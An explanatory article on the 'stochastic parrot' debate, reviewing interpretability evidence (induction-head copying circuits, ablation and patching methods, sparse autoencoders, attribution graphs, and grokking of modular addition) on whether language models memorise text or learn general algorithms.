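# Do large language models learn general circuits or only parrot their training text? The evidence from interpretability

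## The stochastic parrot claim and its rivals

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and estimates what text comes next. Critics hold that these models only recombine wording from their training text, while others hold that training has given them something closer to general methods for solving problems. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, have gathered evidence on the dispute. Emily M. Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and three co-authors introduced the critics' best-known phrase, "stochastic parrot," in 2021 ("stochastic" means governed by chance). People now use the phrase for several claims, and evidence against one may not count against another.

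### What happens inside a language model

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Developers train the model by having it predict real text, one token at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the example "The best pet is a". Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.25. If the next word is "dog", the penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.25, about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5, the penalty would be about 0.69. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its computations, very slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across the training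 text. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Chatbot developers also train the model further to favour following instructions and giving accurate answers.

Any internal mechanism that lowers a language model's prediction error serves the training objective, whether it stores sentences or computes something. Knowing that a model predicts the next word therefore isn't enough to determine how it works.

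The usual design is the transformer. In the description that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give of it, the model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer contains two kinds of component:

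- Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head scores the positions up to the current one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of what it has read to the current residual stream. To continue "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" and not "have", a model has to get the singular "report" past the nearer plural. Only attention heads can carry information across positions in this way.
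- The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms information within one position. Its units are neurons. Each neuron compares the residual stream x with a learned pattern p and adds a vector v of its own, scaled by how well the two match. Summed over all neurons, the output is Σ g(x · p) v, where g is a simple non-linear function.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Each head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so each score is a sum of their contributions.

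A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that represents a property of the input or of the upcoming output. It need not correspond to a single neuron. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and at pictures of it. When researchers forced this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying it was the bridge.

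A circuit is a small set of connected components that together cause a particular behaviour. A circuit need not be general. It might add any two numbers, or it might only complete one memorised telephone number.

### What the 2021 paper claimed

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models can be too big. Most of the paper is about the resources these models use and the harm they can do. They cited an estimate that training one transformer, including an automated search for its design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They objected that web text overrepresents some groups. For example, GPT-2's training data came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men. They also warned of cheap extremist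 propaganda, models leaking private details from their training data, and fluent but wrong translations, such as the one that led Israeli police to arrest a Palestinian man who had posted "good morning". Their recommendations were mostly about planning, energy use and smaller datasets that people can document.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model near the end of a passage on why readers find machine text coherent. It describes the model as a system "for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using "probabilistic information about how they combine" but "without any reference to meaning".

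They had one empirical reason for the last part and two theoretical ones. The empirical reason was that other researchers had removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding and shown that models had been relying on those cues. The first theoretical reason was that training text contains linguistic form without the meanings that go with it. The second was that people who communicate have intentions and form a picture of each other's minds, and a text generator does neither.

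None of these reasons comes from examining a model's internals, though Bender and colleagues wanted that kind of work done. They thought the field would gain more from "understanding how machines are achieving the tasks in question" than from ever higher benchmark scores.

### How the phrase became a claim about mechanisms

The phrase "stitching together" suggests a mechanism, but readers disagree about which one. In *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Manheim took the definition to describe a Markov chain, a process that picks the next word from a table of transition frequencies. A commenter on his essay replied that the stochastic parrots paper makes only the weaker claim that models predict tokens from their context, and pointed out that it treats the move from older models to transformers as a big step.

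The stochastic parrots paper gives some support both to readers who think it equates large language models with older word-counting models and to readers who think it distinguishes them. Bender and colleagues noted that the older models work from about five preceding words or fewer, while transformers take in far more and can write paragraphs that seem coherent. But they also wrote that the older and newer systems differ in the size of their training data and in their possible influence, and did not list computation among the differences. In a later post quoted by a commenter, one of the four authors denied that models are built for verbatim playback and said they parrot smaller spans of text according to how probable each span is.

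The phrase then spread beyond the paper. According to Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*, it grew popular among people who wanted to play down ChatGPT, and Bender soon lost control of it. A writer in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, used it while comparing today's models with hidden Markov models, a statistical method from the 1980s. The writer argued that choosing one word at a time works against new ideas. Lisikh, in the newspaper column *The AI reasoning myth*, dropped the qualifications: "No rules, no logic — just statistical guessing". This claim about what a model contains can be checked.

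*The Parrot is Dead*, an essay in Inference Magazine, argued that if models were stochastic parrots, "we'd basically find a lookup table" inside them, but that researchers had found circuits instead. The essay conceded that the 2021 paper was a work of social science, not a study of model internals. It also defined circuits as general algorithms, which assumes what it needs to show, since a circuit can also retrieve a stored answer.

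For the study of mechanisms, four of the claims that people now make with the phrase matter most:

- A model looks up stored text.
- A model uses only counts of which words follow which.
- A model uses many partial rules, and has no single method that covers a whole class of problems.
- Whatever a model computes, it lacks meaning.

Manheim's own list has seven entries, including the claims that a model cannot revise its beliefs after training and that it has no goals of its own.

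### One sum, four mechanisms

The addition problem 47 + 38 shows how much the possible mechanisms differ. Suppose each number and each sign is one token.

A model that works from **stored answers** returns 85 for 47 + 38 because "47 + 38 = 85" appeared in its training text. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case in a thought experiment that Beckmann and Queloz take up. He imagined a machine that imitates intelligence by using an enormous table of inputs and their outputs. The machine fails on any input missing from the table, so it may answer 47 + 38 but not 38 + 47.

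A perfect score on two-digit sums would prove little, because there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and a model with billions of parameters has room to store them all. But there are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers of up to ten digits. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Bender and colleagues discussed most, has 175 billion parameters, so there are over 500 million pairs for every parameter.

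One reader of the Inference Magazine essay objected that a model is a lookup table whatever happens inside it because, randomness aside, each input has a fixed output. But a table of inputs and outputs can describe any deterministic program, including a pocket calculator's. Block's machine is unusual because it only looks up its answers in such a table.

An n-gram model uses **word-sequence statistics**. It estimates the next word by counting which words followed the previous n − 1 words in its training text. If it uses only the previous three tokens, it predicts from "+ 38 =" and returns the number that most often followed them. It therefore gives the same answer to 47 + 38, 12 + 38 and 90 + 38. A window wide enough to include the whole sum has the same problem as stored answers, because the model has no count for a sequence that was not in its training text.

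**Heuristics** are rules that each cover part of a class of problems and narrow down the answer. For 47 + 38, one rule might be that a sum whose last digits are 7 and 8 ends in 5, and another that a number in the upper forties plus one in the upper thirties makes between 80 and 88. Only 85 satisfies both, so a model could reach it without having seen this sum before. With longer numbers, the rules can leave several possible answers. For 4,747 + 3,838, suppose they fix the last digit and place the total between 8,500 and 8,600. Ten candidates remain, from 8,505 to 8,595, and the correct one is 8,585. A model of this kind would make recognisable mistakes, in which the last digit and rough size are right but a digit in between is wrong.

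A **general algorithm** is one procedure that gives the right answer across a class of problems, including unseen cases. Column addition is an example. To add 47 and 38, you add 7 and 8 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. The same procedure works for pairs of numbers that nobody has ever written down. But it is general only for its class. Ordinary addition gives 14 for nine o'clock plus five hours, while a twelve-hour clock shows two. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a fixed number of steps before each token, and even a correct procedure could run out of steps on very long numbers.

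These mechanisms are less distinct than the example makes them look. Column addition relies on a memorised table of the hundred sums of two single digits. It works for numbers of any length because it reuses that table at every column and passes on the carry.

### What would count against each claim

Correct answers on new inputs are the obvious evidence against lookup, but researchers often cannot tell which inputs are new. Bender and colleagues complained that datasets had grown too large to document, and GPT-3's training data was not public. Researchers can also look for evidence inside the model. If they find a circuit that works out the answer from the parts of the input, and disabling it makes the answers wrong, then the model was not simply looking the answer up. (The next section explains these tests.) Lookup does happen, though. Bender and colleagues cited a demonstration that people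 can extract personal details from a model's training data, and that larger models are more vulnerable to this.

An internal state that tracks something the last few words do not determine would be strong evidence against the claim about word counts. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is one example. The same direction becomes active for descriptions of the bridge in different languages, which share few or no words, and for pictures of it, which share none. This is hard to explain by counting short sequences alone. It is compatible with the view that models use a large stock of shallow rules, a fallback that Beckmann and Queloz include in their account of the sceptical view.

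Partial rules are harder to rule out because a large enough collection of them can give the same answers as a single procedure on every case a researcher has time to test. Disabling parts of the model should help distinguish the two. Disabling one rule should cause errors only in the cases it covers, whereas disabling a shared procedure should cause errors across the whole class of problems.

No circuit could by itself refute the claim that models lack meaning, because the claim depends on a view of what meaning requires, such as contact with the things words refer to, or a speaker who intends to communicate and is accountable for what they say. Someone who holds such a view can accept every circuit reported in the literature. Pocket calculators contain a general algorithm for addition, but hardly anyone thinks they understand numbers. Inferring understanding from a mechanism also requires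 a theory of understanding, and Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge this and supply one.

Bender's later remarks show how easily claims about mechanisms and claims about meaning are confused. In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". As a claim about mechanism, this would be false for any task where a model has a working general algorithm, because the algorithm would reliably give correct answers to new cases. She may instead have meant that nothing in the system aims at truth, and finding a circuit for addition would not refute that. Her reply in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* to people who call humans stochastic parrots too was only about meaning. She said that people reuse phrases because the phrases mean something to them.

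The three claims about mechanism share the weakness of describing "the model" as if it worked in only one way. Beckmann and Queloz arrange the known mechanisms in a hierarchy, from verbatim memory through n-gram statistics and heuristics up to compact circuits that capture a principle, and argue that a single model can contain all of them. They advise asking which mechanisms perform a given task. The same model might recall the answer to 2 + 2, use partial rules for 47 + 38, and write out a ten-digit sum column by column. Several mechanisms can also contribute to one answer. Components add to the same residual stream, so a stored answer to 47 + 38 and a rule about last digits can both raise the score of "85". A researcher who finds one mechanism still has to measure how much of the model's performance on the task it accounts for.

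## How a circuit is found and tested: the copying circuit

Researchers have to show that a model contains and uses a circuit before they can argue about how general it is. One of the best-studied circuits copies from earlier in the text. When a text contains "K Q 7" and "K" later reappears, the circuit makes the model more likely to continue with "Q". Researchers at Anthropic described this circuit in 2021 and named its main component the induction head. The circuit has only two essential parts, so it is a convenient test case for most of the field's methods.

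### Two heads, two steps

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. In a one-layer model, a head can learn that an earlier A makes C more likely after B, but it has to learn this for particular tokens. The two-layer models learned a procedure that largely ignores which tokens they are. Take the string "K Q 7 M 4 K", with each character as one token:

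1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds a mark to the residual stream. The position of Q now holds two pieces of information, "this is Q" and "K came before". The position of 7 holds "this is 7" and "Q came before".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second K compares the current token with these marks. The mark "K came before" is at Q, so the head attends to Q and adds a vector that raises the score of "Q" as the next token.

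A one-layer model cannot implement the copying circuit, because all the attention heads in a layer run at the same time and none of them can use another's output.

The mathematics separates where a head attends from what it copies. If xᵢ is the residual stream at position i, then

Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

The first line is the QK circuit (for "query" and "key"), which sets how strongly position i attends to each position j up to i. The second is the OV circuit ("output" and "value"), which sets what the head moves from the positions it attends to. In an induction head, the QK circuit matches the current token against the marks, and the OV circuit raises the attended token's score.

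Elhage and colleagues checked both parts in the weights of a trained model. A matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches the directions it does not turn, and they should tend to be positive if the matrix matches or copies tokens. The induction heads stood out from the other heads because both of their circuits had strongly positive eigenvalues. The researchers conceded that this is not proof, since a matrix with positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens.

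Weights are much harder to read in large models with MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that repeats. At each token of the repeat, an induction head attends to whatever followed that token the first time, and makes it more likely to come next. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the usual score for the first of these properties. With a sequence of N tokens shown twice, and aᵢⱼ for the attention from position i to position j,

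I = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ aᵢ,ᵢ₋ₙ₊₁, with n = N, summed from i = N + 1 to 2N − 1

A head that always put all its attention in the right place would score 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Models usually have several high-scoring heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) finds 13 to 15 heads that score above 0.3 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

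### What random tokens rule out

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different strings of ten tokens. A randomly chosen string is almost certainly new to the model, so the model can't use stored text or word counts from training to predict what comes next.

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. They gave each model ten random tokens, a target token, ten more random tokens and then the first ten again, and checked whether it predicted the target. Every model with at least 410 million parameters was right in more than 98% of cases. The 160-million-parameter model was right in 52%, and the smallest, with 14 million, in 3%.

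So for this one behaviour, the larger models are not relying on stored text or a fixed table of statistics. But a short program could do the same job by counting which token followed which in the prompt, so the result does not show that the models can infer an abstract rule from examples, let alone that they understand the tokens.

The copying is not perfectly general even within its own class of problems. Niu and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the tokens got rarer, using a token's place in the model's vocabulary list as a stand-in for its rarity. The correlation was about −0.7 or stronger in the larger models for which they give figures. They took this as evidence against Olsson and colleagues' claim that the rule applies "regardless of what A and B are". Interrupting the pattern with ten random tokens before its end, different ones each time, also reduced the largest Pythia model's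 accuracy from 99.9% to 70.7%.

A model may perform worse on rare tokens even if it uses the same mechanism for them. It has had less training on these tokens, so its vectors for them may be less distinct, and the same matching step would then make more mistakes. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for separate copying circuits for common and rare words in five Pythia models and found no reliable evidence that the computations differ. They tested only whole lowercase words, and the four larger models copied at least 92.9% of these correctly in every frequency range.

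### Why a probe shows presence and not use

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal activity. To look for the first step of the copying circuit, they could record the residual stream after the first layer at thousands of positions and train a classifier to identify the previous token from it. If the classifier also succeeds on new text, the residual stream contains the previous token's identity in a form that is easy to read, but if it fails, the information might still be there in a more complicated form.

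A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information. Elhage and colleagues note that whatever a component adds to the residual stream stays there unless another layer removes it. If the previous-token head were in the last layer, a probe on that layer's output could still identify the previous token, but there would be no later head to match against that information, so the previous-token head wouldn't contribute to copying.

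A probe can also compute part of the answer itself. Given the activity from two neighbouring positions, it could learn to identify the previous token even in a model with no previous-token head. Researchers can guard against this by training the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the model. But to learn whether a model uses a piece of information, they have to change that information and see what happens to the output.

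### What breaks when a part is off

Ablation is the simplest such change. Researchers switch a component off, or fix its output at its average, and measure what the model loses. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while the models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion did far worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. This comparison is essential because almost any damage might make a model worse.

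The evidence for the first step is weaker in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026). Ablating eight previous-token heads took one model's copying accuracy from 4.05% to zero, while ablating random heads left it at 4.40%. The two-step account predicts a drop, but the model could barely do the test even before the ablation.

A small effect from ablation can mislead because models have redundant components. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, five heads behave clearly like induction heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating these five removed 60.8% of the benefit the model gets from repetition. Ablating a group of thirty heads that included them removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups. Most of the other twenty-five did almost nothing when ablated alone. Makou and colleagues also discuss the "Hydra effect", in which backup heads contribute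 more after an important one is disabled.

A large effect from ablating a component is also ambiguous, because the component may support the copying without selecting which token to copy. *Reading Without a Reader* compares ablating the top induction head with ablating the MLP in the same layer. In the smallest model, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP. An MLP cannot move information between positions, so it cannot fetch the earlier token, but it may prepare the information or pass it on.

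Olsson and colleagues also suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, which is a model's use of earlier text to predict what comes later. Ablation has narrowed this bolder claim. They measured in-context learning by comparing prediction error at the 50th and 500th tokens. In dozens of models, the ability appeared abruptly early in training, at the same time as the induction heads. They also suggested that the heads could match similar items, such as a word and its translation, as well as identical ones. They rated their evidence as causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones.

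In-context learning can also mean working out a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing induction heads hurt performance on Olsson and colleagues' measure more than removing function-vector heads, which build a compact representation of the task. Removing function-vector heads did more damage on tasks with a few examples. The copying circuit therefore seems to explain one part of in-context learning well, but learning a task from examples less well.

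### Moving activity from one run to another

Activation patching gives a more exact test. Researchers run the model on two prompts and copy a component's activity from one run into the other. For example, the clean prompt could be "K Q 7 M 4 K" and the corrupted prompt "B Q 7 M 4 K". In the corrupted run, the previous-token head marks Q as preceded by B, so the final K has no match.

The researchers then replace that head's output at the position of Q with its output from the clean run. If the two-step account is right, the induction head should find the mark "K came before" and the model should predict Q, even though there is no K before Q in the text. This would be unexpected under most other explanations.

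Makou and colleagues distinguish two directions of patching. Restoring clean activity in a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activity into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If a model has two induction heads and either can produce the behaviour, each can be sufficient while neither is necessary. A previous-token head can be necessary without being sufficient, because its output has no effect unless a later head uses it. "Sufficient" here means sufficient given that the rest of the model still works.

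Testing every part this way is slow. Makou and colleagues counted 80,581 connections between components in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. They used an automatic method called ACDC, which patches one connection at a time and discards it if the output barely changes. Extracting 75 circuits from five models took about 736 GPU hours.

Gradient methods save time by estimating the effect of a patch. If m is the score of "Q" and a is a component's activity, then

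change in m ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) × ∂m/∂a

Suppose the activity is 3 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, and the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of activity. The patch is then estimated to lower the score by 1. One backward pass gives this slope for every component.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from 3 to 1, but in attention it often changes. When a head already puts 99% of its attention on Q, a slightly weaker match changes almost nothing, so the slope is near zero. The method could then rate an essential connection as unimportant, even though removing the match would destroy the copying. Some versions average the slope over several points between the two runs. Even so, when Makou and colleagues compared circuits of equal size in the larger models, the circuits found by one such version kept only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, while those found by ACDC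 kept 79 to 99%.

### How much of the behaviour a circuit explains

Once researchers have picked out a circuit, they can ablate everything else and see how well the model still does. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains, after subtracting what it scores with everything ablated:

F = (circuit − all ablated) / (full model − all ablated)

Suppose a model scores 1.0 on a copying test, the circuit alone scores 0.9, and the model with everything ablated scores 0.2, perhaps because it guesses among five possible answers. Then F = (0.9 − 0.2) / (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. Dividing 0.9 by 1.0 would overstate the circuit's contribution, because by that measure a circuit that contributes nothing would still score 0.2.

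High faithfulness shows that a circuit is nearly sufficient. Researchers test whether it is necessary by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. Makou and colleagues ran both tests on copying. In the four larger models, each circuit alone kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on the kind of input used to find it. Across all five models, accuracy without the circuit was zero in 69 of the 75 cases and at most 0.44% in the others.

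But such percentages depend heavily on how researchers do the test. A looser test keeps every outgoing connection of the components involved, instead of only the connections that the search selected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. When they replaced ablated activity with zeros instead of values from a corrupted prompt, most of the same circuits fell to near chance in the larger models. One likely reason is that zeros put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Researchers also define faithfulness in different ways. Makou and colleagues used the difference between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, where lower is better. Any average can hide inputs on which the circuit fails completely.

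### Several circuits for the same behaviour

More than one circuit could pass all these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 possible interpretations as a series of logic gates, and most of these contradicted one another. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for them in the network, but could not choose between them because both fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

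As the network's hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. People who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Networks trained on several tasks had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four tasks, and a language model learns a vast number. The study also used toy networks. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models has to show why, and they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

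In copying experiments by Makou and colleagues, repeated searches found different circuits. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two circuits typically shared less than 40% of their combined connections. But a circuit found with rare words usually worked on common words, and the reverse was mostly true. The previous-token and induction heads were also among the stable parts, and 85 to 100% of that mechanism appeared in every condition. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to copy after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another, and the method detected the difference.

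So two different wiring diagrams can be two samples of the same mechanism. That leaves the other half of the problem, which is whether one circuit could be running several algorithms. For copying, the best evidence here comes from reading the weights of small models and from interventions where the proposed algorithm predicts an unusual result.

A model may also use several mechanisms for what researchers call one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) proposes grouping examples by the model's internal computation before looking for circuits, and reports that circuits from different variants of one task can work poorly on each other's examples. Testing two circuits on each other's examples is therefore much more informative than comparing their diagrams.

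### Readable features, even in random networks

Heads and MLPs are large components with many jobs, and single neurons often respond to unrelated things. One explanation is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, by storing them as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a vector x from the model as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

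x ≈ Σ zⱼ dⱼ

Each dⱼ is a possible feature and zⱼ is how active it is. Training penalises both the error in rebuilding x and the use of many features at once. In the copying circuit, a sparse autoencoder might find a direction that is active whenever the previous token is K. This would show that the information is there, as a probe would, but researchers would not have to say in advance what to look for.

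In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Pythia models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers, so the models had learned nothing. They had another language model describe each feature, then tested whether the description could be used to identify the tokens that activated it. In many settings, the scores were similar for random and trained models, especially among the larger ones. Text already has structure, and a random network can preserve it, so a feature for "the" is weak evidence of what a model has learned.

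In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact but fixed the autoencoder's feature directions, or the patterns that activate them, at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.73 on using features to edit specific facts, compared with 0.72. The editing result matters because researchers usually answer doubts about features by changing one and seeing the right change in the output. This shows that the direction affects the output, but not that the model itself uses that direction as a unit.

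In another test, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features. When the features varied in frequency, as they do in real text, three of four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of them, while the fourth recovered 43%. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which might have looked like success if the true features had not been known.

Heap and colleagues found one difference between the trained and random models when they measured whether each feature was active on one token or many. In the trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, but this did not happen in the random models. A feature that is active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages is therefore harder to dismiss than one that is active on a single word. A readable label is weak evidence unless the same method fails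 to produce equally good labels from a random network.

### Tracing one answer, and what the trace leaves out

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that explaining a computation requires knowing how features interact across layers, so even a perfect list of features would not be enough. At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed a way to trace these interactions, described in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained cross-layer transcoders, which imitate the model's MLPs using features that are mostly inactive. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

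Replacing the MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model, which is meant to explain the original. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original just 50% of the time. The test used only prompts that the original had answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest ones.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct for these errors by freezing the attention weights at their values from the original run and adding an error term wherever the transcoder is wrong. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

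From this version, the researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. The strength of each connection is the source feature's activity multiplied by the weight connecting it to the next feature. If a feature has an activity of 2 and the weight is 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the next feature's input. Full graphs can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the weakest. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

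One graph shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for saying D, A and G in the right positions, and these raise the score of "DAG". The acronym was made up, so the model was unlikely to be simply recalling it.

The error terms appear in the graph as nodes with nothing leading into them, so a reader can see how much the graph fails to explain. To test the rest of the graph, the researchers strengthen or weaken a feature in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They report that the changes generally matched the predictions in direction and pattern, with some deviations. Since the graph covers one prompt, it does not show that the model would handle another acronym the same way.

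Because attention is frozen, an attribution graph can't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another, which is the central step in copying. On "K Q 7 M 4 K", a graph could show information going from Q to the prediction "Q", but not why the head at the second K attended to Q instead of 7. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show which information moved between positions, but "not why the model moved that information". In the acronym graph, the word "National" has hardly any influence on the answer. They suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where the heads attend, which the graph leaves out. They suggest studying the QK circuits separately, as Elhage and colleagues did when they found the matching step in the weights of a two-layer model.

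## How training can replace memorised answers with a general rule

The copying circuit works on strings that were not in a model's training text, so training can produce a more general ability than recall of stored text. Researchers can watch this happen in some small networks, which first memorise answers and only much later learn a rule for working them out. In one case, researchers have described the rule almost completely. It is less clear whether large language models go through the same change.

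### Grokking

Researchers call this late success "grokking". According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on equations of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ is an operation such as addition or division. Each number was a separate symbol with no digits, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7. They trained the models on some of the equations and tested them on the rest.

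Most of the arithmetic was modular, meaning that numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. In the best-known run, the network trained on half of all the equations for division with modulus 97. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps. It made very little progress on the unseen equations until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right.

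The delay shrank with larger training sets, until accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose almost together. In a task about combining permutations of five objects, when the training set held about 25 to 30% of the equations, reducing that share by one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. On some operations, the networks never generalised. For x³ + xy² + y with modulus 97, they only memorised the training set, even when it contained 95% of the equations.

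### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found the rule that a one-layer transformer uses for modular addition. It works like a clock face. With modulus 12, take 7 + 8:

1. Place the twelve numbers around a circle, 30 degrees apart. Then 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240.
2. Add the angles. The sum is 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees.
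3. Read off the number at 90 degrees, which is 3.

Nothing special has to happen when the sum passes 12, because a full turn ends where it began.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and its attention and MLP layers combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The cosines of 210 and 240 degrees are −0.87 and −0.5, and the sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The identities give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 for their sum, which is the point at 90 degrees. The output weights then score each possible answer c by cos(90° − 30°c). The score is 1 for c = 3, about 0.87 for 2 and 4, and −1 for 9, which is on the opposite side of the circle from 3.

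The lead over 2 and 4 is small, and a second circle helps. Suppose it places successive numbers 150 degrees apart. The sum lands at 90 degrees again, and so does 3, but 2 and 4 now score −0.87. With both circles added together, 3 scores 2 and no other answer scores more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely had modulus 113 and used five circles. Its score for an answer c was approximately

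score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), with wₖ = 2πk / 113

where k takes five values, called the key frequencies, and αₖ is the strength of each circle.

Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, a standard technique that continually pulls a network's parameters towards zero. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but it took about 10,000 passes through the training set to get nearly all the unseen pairs right.

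The formula above accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The researchers also tested it by ablation, removing frequencies from the scores. Removing any one key frequency made the network clearly worse, while removing any other did no harm. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss, which measures prediction error, fell by 70%. In the MLP's activity, they identified ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the loss of about 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

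This is stronger evidence than faithfulness alone, because the proposed rule specified in advance what the network should be able to do without. Few circuits in larger models have been described by an equation this complete. But the network handles only a small class of problems. It has no symbol for 114 and can't add two multi-digit numbers.

### What happens before the jump

Nanda and colleagues used the rule to study how the network changed during training. At each stage they measured how well it did with only the key frequencies, and how well it did on its training pairs with those frequencies removed. Removing them should hardly affect a network that relies on memorised answers.

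For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs and did not use the key frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied more and more on these frequencies, even for pairs it had already memorised, but its loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. That loss then dropped suddenly as the network discarded what it had memorised, well after the rule had formed.

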